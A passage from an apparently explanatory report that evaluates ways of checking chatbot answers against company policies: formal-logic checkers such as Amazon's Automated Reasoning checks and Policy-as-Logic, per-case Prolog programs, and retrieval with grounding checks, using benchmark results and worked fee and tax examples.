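Three language models make this translation independently, and the solver compares the results by meaning rather than wording, so "not more than 12 months" and "12 months or less" count as the same. Let *P* be the premises and *C* the conclusion. A translation supports the pair if it entails "if *P*, then *C*" and does not entail that *P* is false. The second condition rules out translations that entail "if *P*, then *C*" only because they make *P* false. The confidence score is the share of translations that support the pair. If two models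 conclude that the visitor cannot enter and the third concludes that the visitor can, the two readings score 2/3 and 1/3. By default, all three models must agree, but they can still misread a vague sentence in the same way.

The table lists the possible verdicts in the order the system tests for them. *M* stands for the encoded policy, ∧ means "and", and ⊨ means "entails".

| Verdict | Condition | Meaning |
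|---|---|---|
| Too Complex | The text or its translation exceeds a size limit | The system cannot check the answer |
| Translation Ambiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | The models disagree about what the text means |
| No Translations | The models cannot express the text in the policy's variables | The policy may not cover the subject |
| Impossible | *M* ⊨ ¬*P* | The stated facts contradict the rules |
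| Invalid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ ¬*C* | The rules and facts exclude the claim |
| Valid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ *C* | The rules and facts entail the claim |
| Satisfiable | Neither *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ *C* nor *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ ¬*C* | The claim is undetermined |

The solver has to rule out Impossible first, because facts that contradict the rules meet the conditions for both Valid and Invalid. If the rules contradicted one another in every case, the solver would return Impossible for every question it received.

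Only a verdict of Valid counts as approval. When an answer contains several claims, the worst verdict applies to the whole answer. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the service as "detect mode only". It doesn't block answers, so the company using it needs its own software to decide whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer for more information.

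### A senior with $35.40

An and colleagues illustrate the system with the park's price list. Admission costs $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40 percent discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits at $0.60 each, in batches of five, and use each one as a dollar toward up to half of their final admission. Using credits limits the discount to 25 percent. Visitors then pay a 10 percent tax on whatever they spend.

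A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers, "No, $35.40 is not enough." Here is the price with no credits and with 15:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Spending before tax | $32.50 | $9 for credits + $23.125 in cash = $32.125 |
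| Spending after tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits the senior is 35 cents short, but with them the senior can get in with about six cents left. The solver returned Satisfiable, with one scenario where the answer is true and another where it is false. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, judged the answer valid. Both noted that credits reduce the discount but dismissed them without calculating the price. These models are old now, and a single puzzle can't show how often a model would make this kind of mistake.

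Satisfiable is a slightly odd verdict here. The senior asked whether they *can* visit, and there is a way to do so, so most people would call the answer "No" wrong. The encoded policy treats buying credits as a missing fact, but it is a choice the senior can make. The verdict also depends on how the models interpret the price list. If "final admission" excluded the processing fee, the senior could use only $14.06 in credits, and $35.40 would not be enough, assuming the discount is automatic.

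### The main test

An and colleagues built their benchmark from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about long documents in which many answers are correct only under certain conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and added 186 that a checker should not approve. They created these by removing necessary conditions, reversing answers or merging contradictory ones, and by including 14 questions that the documents do not answer. Because language models can respond differently each time, they ran all 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody vetted the encoded policies before the runs.

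Amazon's checker approved 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, a recall of 14.9 percent. It also approved 10 wrong answers out of 1,689 decisions in total, which gives a soundness of 99.4 percent.

The researchers compared it with other methods. In some, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the document and judged the answer, either alone or by a vote of three. Others used prompts from FACTS Grounding, a test of whether answers keep to a given document. The researchers also compared it with MiniCheck, RefChecker and SelfCheckGPT, which are tools for detecting unsupported claims, and with Logic-LM, LINC and Proof of Thought, which translate text into logic too but formalize the rules again for each question.

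| Method | Soundness (%) | Recall (%) | Correct answers approved | False approvals | Wrong share of approvals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checker, three of three translations agree | 99.4 | 14.9 | 169 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Amazon's checker, two of three agree | 99.2 | 16.9 | 191 | 14 | 6.8 |
| Amazon's checker, one translation | 98.4 | 28.0 | 317 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Three model judgments, all agree | 98.2 | 32.4 | 366 | 30 | 7.6 |
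| Three model judgments, two agree | 97.9 | 36.3 | 410 | 35 | 7.9 |
| Single model judge | 97.9 | 35.4 | 400 | 35 | 8.0 |
| Single model judge with extended thinking | 97.1 | 55.0 | 622 | 49 | 7.3 |
| FACTS Grounding, by text span | 95.0 | 70.6 | 798 | 85 | 9.6 |
| FACTS Grounding, JSON format | 94.6 | 70.5 | 797 | 92 | 10.3 |
| FACTS Grounding, whole response | 83.8 | 87.6 | 991 | 274 | 21.7 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 93.0 | 86.3 | 976 | 118 | 10.8 |
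| RefChecker | 91.9 | 76.0 | 860 | 137 | 13.7 |
| MiniCheck | 88.5 | 84.4 | 954 | 195 | 17.0 |
| LINC | 99.9 | 6.6 | 75 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Logic-LM | 98.0 | 18.6 | 210 | 33 | 13.6 |
| Proof of Thought | 88.8 | 72.2 | 817 | 189 | 18.8 |

Only Amazon's checker and LINC reached the researchers' target of 99 percent soundness. LINC failed to formalize 696 of the 1,689 items at all, whereas Amazon's checker failed on five.

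Requiring three matching translations cut false approvals from 27 to 10, but it also lowered the checker's recall by almost half. In a separate experiment on slightly fewer items, the researchers gave a panel of model judges the extracted rules in place of the original document. The panel's recall fell only from 29.0 to 24.7 percent, and its false approvals fell from 26 to 18. Translating the answers, rather than extracting the rules, therefore probably caused much of the checker's lost recall.

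The researchers acknowledge that their mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make. Their version of the data is also not public, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

### How good is 99.4 percent?

A checker that approves nothing always has perfect soundness. On this benchmark, a checker that approved everything would have scored 67 percent, because two thirds of the answers were correct. A checker that approved 179 answers at random, as many as Amazon's checker approved, would have been wrong about roughly 59 of them and still had a soundness of 96.5 percent.

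The share of approved answers that were wrong is more informative. It was 5.6 percent for Amazon's checker and 7.3 percent for the single judge with extended thinking, which approved more than three times as many correct answers. This small difference is uncertain because the checker approved only 179 answers, so its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 10 percent. Repeated runs of the same items weaken the evidence further.

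An and colleagues agree that their measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. They preferred soundness to precision because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any one request is to produce a wrong answer that gets approved. But the figure applies to a company's own chatbot only if the chatbot drafts wrong answers about as often as the benchmark contains them. It also doesn't much help someone who has received an approved answer and wants to know whether to trust it.

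Their main defence is that a false approval does far more harm than a deferral, in which the system revises the answer or passes the question to staff. On the benchmark, the judge with extended thinking approved 453 more correct answers than Amazon's checker and 39 more wrong ones, or about 12 extra correct answers for each extra wrong one. By this rough estimate, Amazon's checker is the better choice only if one false approval does more harm than holding back 12 correct answers. But Amazon's checker approved only about 17 correct answers for each wrong one. If a false approval does more harm than holding back 17 correct answers, the company should approve nothing and let staff answer every question.

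Amazon's checker is therefore the best of the three options only in a fairly narrow range. Even there, LINC would do slightly better, although its lead depends on its having made only one false approval, and few companies would want a checker that recognises only one correct answer in fifteen. Both thresholds rise if the chatbot is more accurate. They would be roughly 110 and 160 if one draft in 20 were wrong and the methods otherwise performed as they did in the test. Cost ratios that high are realistic, since Air Canada had to pay Moffatt $812.02 and a reply from an employee may cost a few dollars. The researchers are probably right that false approvals cost much more than deferrals, but that alone doesn't make their checker a better choice than a model judge or no automation.

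### "Up to 99% accuracy"

Amazon advertises the product with a different claim, "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which appeared in the launch notice, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The accompanying blog post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not define the measure. AWS repeated the figure in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

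Recall, the natural measure of how well a checker detects correct responses, was 14.9 percent in the main test. Accuracy, if it means the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 percent, less than a checker would get by approving everything. The advertised 99 percent most likely refers to soundness, but a company that took the advertisement literally would expect the checker to recognise nearly every correct answer.

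"Up to" does allow for better results on a carefully vetted policy. An and colleagues measured this for one company.

### What vetting changed

The researchers encoded Ryanair's refund policy twice, once automatically and once with human help. They made 62 test items from sentences copied from the policy and from questions and answers written by a language model or by three people. Of these items, 44 were correct and 18 were incorrect.

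| | Without vetting | With vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 11 of 44 | 20 of 44 |
| False approvals | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Soundness | 96.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |
| Share of all decisions that were right | 43.6% | 61.3% |

This is an improvement, and the verdicts helped the researchers find what to fix. A verdict of Translation Ambiguous or No Translations usually meant that a variable was missing or badly described. A verdict of Impossible indicated conflicting rules, often because the automatic translation had missed an exception elsewhere in the document, as it did for passengers denied boarding.

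However, the test was small, so its twenty error-free approvals are compatible with a true error rate as high as 14 percent. The researchers also ran some of the test items while revising the policy and held back only about a third, so the figures may overstate the vetted version's performance. Even after vetting, the checker withheld more than half of the correct answers.

Vetting this one policy took several hours of work. According to An and colleagues, the process requires significant human effort upfront, especially for long documents, although a company can reuse the vetted policy for every later question. Documents are hard to encode without human effort if they contain numerical tables, cross-references, unstated assumptions, ambiguous pronouns or rules with implicit time limits.

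Amazon has since automated part of the job. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced a tool that works out which changes would make an encoded policy pass a company's tests, and another that rewrites variable descriptions to reduce ambiguity. The first tool makes good tests more important, because rules that pass a poor set of tests may still differ from the source. In December 2026, Amazon also launched Greenlight, a service to check agents' actions. *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Greenlight also infers rules that nobody wrote down, so a company would need to make sure that its authoritative source supports them.

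### Revising answers with the solver's help

A deferred answer need not go to a member of staff. When the checker doesn't approve an answer, it returns either the rules the answer broke or two scenarios, one in which the answer is true and one in which it is false. A language model can use these to rewrite the answer. The park's chatbot could see from the two scenarios that the answer depends on credits, and reply that $35.40 is not enough *without credits*.

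An and colleagues tried this with vetted policies from six businesses. The checker found 9 percent of the answers Valid at first and 46 percent after three rounds of revision. Success depended heavily on the original verdict. Within five rounds, 83.3 percent of Invalid answers and 68.8 percent of Satisfiable ones became Valid, compared with 40 percent of those with No Translations, 24.6 percent of the ambiguous ones and none of the Impossible ones. This makes sense, because rewriting an answer can supply a missing condition but cannot add a missing variable or repair two rules that clash.

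The gain was much smaller with the benchmark's unvetted policies. The share of Valid answers rose from 10.5 to 19.2 percent after three rounds and to 23.6 percent after ten.

In both experiments, the same checker guided the revisions and determined whether they had succeeded, so a rewrite that exploited a fault in the encoded policy would have counted as a success. On the benchmark, a panel of three model judges also assessed the final answers. The published percentages imply that the panel rejected about 53 of the 123 answers that Amazon's checker had approved. Some of those 53 may have been correct, since a similar panel rejected most of the correct answers in the main test. It is therefore unclear how many of the revised answers in the 46 percent were correct.

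Revision also takes time. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, because three models have to translate the answer. A first check and three more after revisions would take 20 to 60 seconds, plus the time to rewrite the answer. The service can only check complete answers, so the chatbot can't show its reply word by word in the meantime. This delay hardly matters for support email but is long for a live chat.

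### What a Valid verdict leaves out

The checker can return Valid after checking only part of an answer. The AWS manual gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the encoded policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether the note is genuine, the checker may return Valid. The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as text it could not translate, and AWS advises companies to treat such text as a warning.

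This limitation matters for invented rules because an encoded policy is unlikely to have a variable for a rule that doesn't exist. Suppose Cursor had encoded its subscription terms, and its AI had written an email that gave the correct price but made up the one-device limit. The checker might return Valid for the price and No Translations for the limit. AWS's published ranking of verdicts determines the overall result, and it does not include No Translations. If Cursor's software checked only the overall result, it might send the email. Withholding any answer that contains an untranslated claim would be safer, but the checker would then approve even fewer correct answers.

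The solver also takes the premises as given, and they can come from the agent's answer as well as the customer's question. Suppose a passenger whose grandmother has died asks about the reduced fare, and the agent replies, "Because you asked before departure, the reduced fare applies." Under the simple bereavement rule, the conclusion follows from the premises, so the solver will label it Valid even if the passenger first asked a week after flying home. The service returns the premises with the verdict, so the airline's software can compare them with the booking record before it sends the reply.

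## Letting a solver work out the answer

Amazon's checker examines an answer that a language model has already written, so it has to catch any rule the model made up. A stricter design keeps the model from writing such a rule at all. The model only extracts the facts of the customer's case, a solver derives the result from the encoded policy, and ordinary software turns that result into a reply. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) is less strict. It puts formal rules in the model's prompt as guidance for answering questions about company finances, but the model still writes the answer.

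Nair and colleagues at IBM built a system of the stricter kind, called Policy-as-Logic. They tested it mainly on problems from *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 816 problems based on American Airlines' baggage fees, US income tax forms and the rules for trading players in the National Basketball Association (NBA).

### From a baggage question to a price

One of the airline problems, which Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DEONTICBENCH*, reprint, concerns a passenger called Linda. She is flying Business Class from Charlotte to Phoenix on a $186 ticket and wants to know the total cost of her trip with these items:

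| Item | Length + width + height | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Small backpack | 37 in | 8 lb |
| 2. Luggage box | 77 in | 95 lb |
| 3. Backpack | 80 in | 74 lb |
| 4. Backpack | 63 in | 54 lb |
| 5. Backpack | 88 in | 52 lb |

Policy-as-Logic would handle her question in five steps, the first of which happens only once per policy:

1. **Encoding.** Claude Opus 4.7 reads the baggage policy and translates it into an answer set program, the type of program with defaults described earlier. This step also produces a schema, which is a form listing the facts the program needs, such as the route and the weight of each bag.
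2. **Extraction.** Another language model reads Linda's question and fills in the form. It never sees the policy.
3. **Grounding.** Software turns the completed form into logical statements and replaces the variables in the general rules with Linda's particular bags.
4. **Solving.** A solver called Clingo finds the outcomes that fit the rules and the facts.
5. **Interpretation.** Software converts the outcome into a reply, for example by changing cents into dollars.

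Linda can take the small backpack on board for free, so she has four bags to check. Business Class includes two free checked bags, the third costs $150 and the fourth costs $200. Bags that are too large or too heavy also carry a surcharge. For items 2, 3 and 5, it is $200 each, whichever bags are free. Item 4's surcharge depends on whether it is one of the free bags, because they have a higher weight limit. It is $30 for size if the bag is free and $100 for weight if Linda pays for it. The total is $1,166 if item 4 is free and $1,236 if it isn't.

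*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) points out that the policy text in RuleArena does not say which of a passenger's bags are the free ones. RuleArena's answer key assumes the choice that is cheapest for the passenger, and Nair and colleagues added an instruction that makes the solver assume it too. The assumption is reasonable, but it did not come from the policy, so an airline using this system would have to confirm that its staff really charge passengers this way. Otherwise, the $1,166 price could itself be an invented entitlement.

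### Results in four domains

Nair and colleagues tried four open-weight models, which anyone can download, in the extraction step. They also gave each model the full policy and asked for the answer directly, with and without a worked example. A fourth set of questions, from another dataset, was about whether workplace messages complied with a code of conduct.

The table gives the share of exactly correct answers. The first figure in each cell is the better of the two prompting results, and the second is for Policy-as-Logic.

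| Model | Airline fees | Income tax | NBA trades | Workplace conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.38 → 1.00 | 0.10 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.48 | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 0.07 → 0.94 | 0.07 → 0.31 | 0.39 → 0.50 | 0.96 → 0.94 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0.07 → 0.97 | 0.03 → 0.31 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.96 → 0.97 |
| Granite-4.1 8B | 0.01 → 0.61 | 0.00 → 0.31 | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.96 → 0.93 |

The airline results are excellent for three of the four models. Granite, by far the smallest, often filled in the form incorrectly. It recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a domestic US flight, so the solver applied domestic fees and returned $2,249 instead of $2,314. Granite made the same mistake with Toronto, Tokyo and Nagoya. Keeping the policy away from the model stops it from making up a fee, but the solver can still apply the wrong fee from the policy if the model gets the passenger's details wrong.

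Basketball trades require more facts, and Granite sometimes confused them. In one case it entered a player's new salary of $30 million where his old salary of $16 million belonged, and the solver missed a violation. The three larger models all scored exactly 0.41 on the hardest trades, which suggests that the same gaps in the encoding also caused errors for all of them.

The solver did not help with workplace conduct. One of the rules is "Do not work under the influence of drugs or alcohol." Once a model has decided whether a message describes someone doing that, the solver has nothing left to derive. When one message gave a reminder that using vape pens before meetings was against the rules, Granite treated the message itself as a violation. Nair and colleagues conclude that their method suits objective criteria, such as the weight of a bag, better than criteria that call for judgement.

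They also reworded each question in six ways, for example by adding distractions or making the customer sound frustrated. Policy-as-Logic with GPT-OSS still got 98 percent of the reworded airline questions right. Without the solver, the same model's accuracy fell from 38 to 27 percent with no worked example and from 37 to 17 percent with one. On the reworded tax questions, Policy-as-Logic scored between 24 and 29 percent, while direct prompting scored zero with all four models. The zeros are suspicious, since GPT-OSS had answered 29 percent of the easiest tax questions correctly before the rewording. The test itself may have contributed, for example through the format of the answers.

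Policy-as-Logic also usually uses fewer tokens (the words or pieces of words that models process), because the extraction model reads a form instead of a whole policy. An airline question took an average of 1,175 tokens, compared with 11,684 for prompting without an example. The reduction was proportionally smaller for basketball (2,879 against 21,846) and tax (4,143 against 9,816). For workplace conduct, Policy-as-Logic used almost twice as many tokens as prompting, because the form was longer than the rules.

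### Four models with the same tax score

All four models scored 0.31 on income tax, and their scores also matched at each level of difficulty: 0.58 on the easiest problems, 0.28 on the middle ones and 0.07 on the hardest. Models of such different sizes are unlikely to have made the same number of harmful extraction errors at every level. A fault in something they shared is more likely, whether in the encoded tax rules, the form or the software that translates between them. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their encodings have "known gaps".

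Mistakes in RuleArena's answer key cannot explain most of this. Xiao and Cai found that the program behind the key ignores the tax form's instruction to enter zero when a certain subtotal is negative. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 answers, but Policy-as-Logic got about 207 wrong. The key also relies on a few assumptions that the supplied forms do not state, but newer models still matched it on most of the problems. Given the tax forms and asked to reason step by step, Haiku 5.5 matched the original key on 209 of the 300 problems, GPT6 Luna on 241 and Gemma 4 31B on 195. Gemma is smaller than three of the four models that Nair and colleagues used, yet without a solver it got more than twice as many right as Policy-as-Logic, which got 93.

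These errors are particularly worrying for an agent that explains rules. The solver returned exactly one result for each tax problem, so nothing in its output distinguished the 93 correct amounts from the 207 wrong ones. Rewording the question would not have exposed most of the errors either, because a faulty encoding gives the same wrong answer each time. But a fault in the encoding is in one place, so repairing it improves the answers for every customer.

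### A new program for every case

Dou and colleagues took a different approach in DeonticBench, a collection of 6,232 problems about federal taxes, airline baggage, state housing law and immigration appeals. A model reads the rules and the facts of one case, then writes a complete Prolog program for that case alone. A Prolog system runs the program and prints the answer. The model therefore still has to compose the rules, in code instead of English, and again for every question.

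The researchers compared three methods: answering directly, writing a program without examples, and writing one after seeing worked examples. They reported results on small sets of hard problems. They had three models write programs for every problem, twice each, and kept the problems where at least one attempt failed. People then removed the ambiguous ones. Selecting problems on which programs had failed probably makes programming look somewhat worse relative to direct answers.

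The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 80 hard airline problems and the 35 hard problems that ask for an amount of tax.

| Model | Airline: direct | Airline: program | Airline: program with examples | Tax: direct | Tax: program | Tax: program with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 37.8 | 18.5 | 90.8 | 33.5 | 44.4 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
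| GPT-5.2 | 29.9 | 2.5 | 77.9 | 20.7 | 27.6 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 47.0 | 25.6 | 95.5 | 29.5 | 45.8 | 26.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 85.8 | 41.2 | 21.9 | 21.6 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, and the tax figures have margins of error of about 15 points either way, but the effect of examples on the airline problems is too large to be chance. Every airline case uses the same policy, so a worked example already contains most of the fee rules in Prolog. It probably also includes the unwritten assumption about free bags, since the reference program for Linda's case tries every choice of two free bags and keeps the lowest total. A model that has seen such a program can copy the rules and change the facts, which is close to using a policy encoded in advance. Tax programs tend to encode only the sections that a case needs, which may be why examples helped less there.

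No method was best on every task. Direct answers generally did better on yes-or-no questions about tax law, while programs did better on housing law, though no model did well on it. Dou and colleagues also trained an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, first on their reference programs and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for programs that gave the right answer. After this training, its score with examples on the hard airline problems rose from 15.9 to 60.4 percent, but its score on tax amounts stayed below 10 percent.

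Across the benchmark, writing programs led to more abstentions and fewer wrong answers than answering directly. Abstentions here include only programs that crash or run out of time, and answers that the scoring software cannot read. A crash doesn't mean the model has identified a gap in the rules, but it is still useful to a company because software can detect it and pass the question to a member of staff.

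Many programs ran but gave the wrong answer. Dou and colleagues examined hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 had failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93 percent of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax problems with numerical answers, the most common cause was recording facts wrongly, such as a person's filing status.

### How much better is the solver?

Nair and colleagues compared Policy-as-Logic's airline results with other people's attempts to have models write programs, for which they quoted DeonticBench scores of at most 40 percent. The comparison is unfair because those scores are for programs written without examples, and several models scored between 78 and 96 percent when given examples. The DeonticBench figures also come from problems selected for being hard, whereas Policy-as-Logic ran on all 300 airline problems in RuleArena. Its scores of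 94 to 100 percent may still be the best, but the evidence doesn't show a gap of more than 50 percentage points.

The comparison with prompting has a similar weakness, because Nair and colleagues tested only open-weight models. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues gave the airline problems to o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, with one worked example. It got 164 of the 300 right, or 55 percent, while the best prompting score in the later study was 38 percent. Prompted models also had to guess which bags were free, while Policy-as-Logic had the cheapest arrangement built in. For example, an answer of $1,236 for Linda would be marked wrong even though it applies every stated fee correctly.

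*Confidently Wrong* describes a similar system and compares it with stronger closed models, though its authors work for Aethis, the company that makes the system. The system got all 20 deliberately difficult construction insurance cases right. So did GPT-5.4 in one configuration, and three other model configurations each missed the same case. The system's perfect score is also weaker evidence of accuracy because it measures agreement with the formal rules the researchers had encoded. In a more independent test, the system was significantly more accurate than each of three leading models on 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal problems by other researchers.

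The better argument for the solver in that study is stability. Between March and April 2026, GPT-5.4's score on a larger set of insurance cases rose from 96.6 to 100 percent, although the prompt and the model's name had not changed. This change was an improvement, but a company that had tested its agent in March would not have known how it behaved in April. An encoded policy changes only when someone edits it, but the model that extracts the facts can still change, so a company would need to keep testing that step.

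### Tax returns and the cost of a mistake

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of encoding rules in advance. It used 100 invented tax cases governed by nine sections of the US tax code, which the dataset's creators had edited to remove ambiguity. In one method, the model calculated the tax directly. In another, it wrote a Prolog program containing both the rules and the facts. In a third, people had already translated the statutes into Prolog, and the model translated only the facts, with the five most similar solved cases as examples.

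The researchers also estimated what each method would cost if the company offering it had to pay for its mistakes:

- If the system overstates the tax, the cost is the amount overpaid.
- If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 and by more than 10 percent of the correct amount, the cost is a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall.
- If it doesn't answer, the cost is $270, the average that Americans spend on filing their taxes.
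- Otherwise, the cost is zero.

The average over all 100 cases is the break-even price, the least the company could charge without losing money. It leaves out the cost of running the models and of encoding the statutes by hand.

| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5, program for each case | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
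| GPT-5, statutes encoded by hand | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-5, encoded by hand, two runs agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29.28 |
| GPT-4.1, encoded by hand | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1, encoded by hand, two runs agree | 81 | 5 | 14 | $40.08 |
| GPT-4.1, encoded by hand, agrees with direct answer | 47 | 0 | 53 | $143.10 |

When GPT-5 wrote a program for each case instead of answering directly, it gave roughly half as many wrong answers but also 23 fewer correct ones. Of the answers it gave this way, 80 percent were right, compared with 76 percent of its direct answers. Encoding the statutes by hand raised the share to 91 percent and left only five cases unanswered.

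The bottom row shows the most cautious setup, in which GPT-4.1 answered only when two quite different methods gave the same amount. None of its 47 answers was wrong, but with so few answers the true error rate could still be as high as 6 percent. The caution was also expensive under this formula, because each of the 53 unanswered cases cost $270.

The prices depend heavily on a few large mistakes. With the hand-encoded statutes, GPT-4.1 made eight errors and GPT-5 made nine, but GPT-4.1's errors cost about $23,400 in total and GPT-5's cost about $230. Requiring two runs to agree therefore saved a lot of money with GPT-4.1 and lost a little with GPT-5. The estimates are very uncertain, since one more large error among 100 cases could change them completely. They also make the systems look somewhat better than they are, because understating someone's tax by $4,000 is counted as costing nothing,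 even though the taxpayer would still owe the money. A company could adapt the method to refunds by replacing the penalties with its own costs, but it would need to know how large its agent's errors are as well as how often they happen.

### Encoding in advance or case by case

GPT-5 answered 53 cases correctly with a program for each case and 86 with statutes encoded in advance. The encoding doesn't account for all of that improvement, because the model also saw solved examples. The encoding was also close to ideal, since the dataset's creators wrote it and it gives the right answer in all 100 cases when the facts are right. The tax results for Policy-as-Logic show how much less accurate the answers can be when a language model writes the encoding and leaves gaps.

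Dou and colleagues preferred a new program for each case because a mistake affects only one answer and nobody has to update a library of encoded laws as the laws change. This makes sense for housing law, where rules differ between states and each question may involve different statutes. But most companies have one refund policy and get thousands of questions about it. Encoding the policy in advance gives them a major advantage, because people can review the rules before any customer relies on them. If the model writes a new program for each question, it could invent a rule each time, and a customer will usually want the answer before anyone could read the code.

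Reviewers of an encoded policy need to check more than its answers to test questions. Xiao and Cai found faults in 20 of DeonticBench's published reference programs, even though the benchmark had accepted the answers from all 20. One program concerned a married couple with a taxable income of $42,876, and it passed because it correctly confirmed that they owed $7,208. But it left out the lower limits of the higher tax brackets, so it could also derive a tax of $5,820 or $964, and would have confirmed either amount if queried.

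## The case for retrieving the text and checking each claim against it

An encoded policy is a second version of the rules, and where it differs from the original, the original counts. People who favour retrieval conclude that an agent should work from the original. A tribunal deciding a dispute will read the policy itself, as Rivers read Air Canada's bereavement page, rather than run the encoded version. Translating a policy into logic also forces the encoder to settle matters the policy leaves open, such as who counts as a close relative.

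A quotation is also easy to check, because a customer or employee can compare it with the source without knowing formal logic. Companies that sell AI research tools to lawyers have made a similar argument. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of them, Casetext, which promised that its assistant did not make up facts because it answered only from "known, reliable data sources" or not at all.

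Some of the best evidence for working from the original text comes from *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), which compared tables of the states' unemployment insurance laws with answers from STARA, a research tool that searches state statutes and cites the ones it relies on. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling the tables by hand. In 181 cases, STARA reported a provision that the tables lacked. The researchers read the statutes and found that STARA was right in 135 of those cases, so the experts had left out many provisions when they restated the statutes as tables. Because STARA cited its sources, the researchers could settle each disagreement by reading the law.

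### From a document to an answer

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software splits the documents into passages, often a paragraph or a numbered section each, and builds an index of them. A short passage may separate a rule from the sentence that limits it, while a long one may cover so many subjects that a search for any one of them misses the passage. STARA adds context to each passage, including definitions, cross-references and the larger provision it belongs to.

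The software first searches the index for passages relevant to the question. A lexical search, such as the widely used BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. A dense search compares embeddings, so it can match "getting my money back" to a passage about refunds. The software then gives a language model the question and the few highest-ranked passages, usually with an instruction to answer only from those passages and to cite or quote the one that supports each statement. Magesh and colleagues compare this to an open-book exam.

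The model may not follow the instruction, so a well-designed system checks the draft before the customer sees it. Ordinary software can easily catch invented quotations by searching the passage for the exact words. Paraphrases take more work, because a language model has to break the answer into separate claims and a grounding check then has to test each claim against its passage.

Suppose a chatbot working from the simple bereavement rule answers, "The reduced fare covers grandparents, and you can ask for it up to 90 days after buying your ticket." The rule supports the first claim but not the second, because the passenger must ask before departure. A check of the whole answer might miss the false claim because the other one is true.

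Splitting an answer into separate claims can also cause errors. If a model divides "you pay the reduced fare if you ask before departure" into "you pay the reduced fare" and "you ask before departure", the check will test an unconditional promise that the chatbot never made.

### How a grounding check decides

The simplest checks compare values. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system that checks AI-written reports on damaged medical devices against the information the assessor supplied. It compares dates, numbers and identifiers directly, treating 2024-11-03 and 03.11.2024 as the same date. A checker for refund answers could compare prices and deadlines the same way.

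For free text, the system compares embeddings and flags statements that are not similar enough to anything in the source. It detected over 83 percent of made-up values and 72 percent of made-up statements.

Testing a claim by its similarity to the retrieved passage is risky for rules, because a rule and its opposite can use nearly the same words. "You may request the fare after travel" and "you may not request the fare after travel" differ only by a "not". A better test is whether the claim must be true if the passage is. Developers usually have a language model make this judgement, and many such checkers return a score. The company then chooses a threshold. A higher threshold lets through fewer unsupported claims but holds back more supported ones. The grounding checkers in Amazon's comparison approved far more correct answers than Amazon's own checker did, but also far more wrong ones.

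### Citations that exist and citations that support

An AI tool can attach a real citation to a false claim. When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, the research tool Lexis+ AI described a case and gave its citation. The case exists, but the judge is fictional. LexisNexis, which makes the tool, had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet that standard by answering every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education*.

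Their own definition is stricter. They call a correct answer grounded if its citations support its main claims, misgrounded if the citations don't support them, and ungrounded if the claims have no citations. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded.

Computer scientists often use "grounded" more loosely, for any answer that keeps to the passages the model received, even if the search returned the wrong ones. A grounding check can usually test only for this. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source must support the claim for the right jurisdiction and date, and that evaluators should also consider the legal authorities an answer omits.

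### A faithful quotation and a false entitlement

The danger of an omission is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose an airline's policy contains these three sections, many pages apart:

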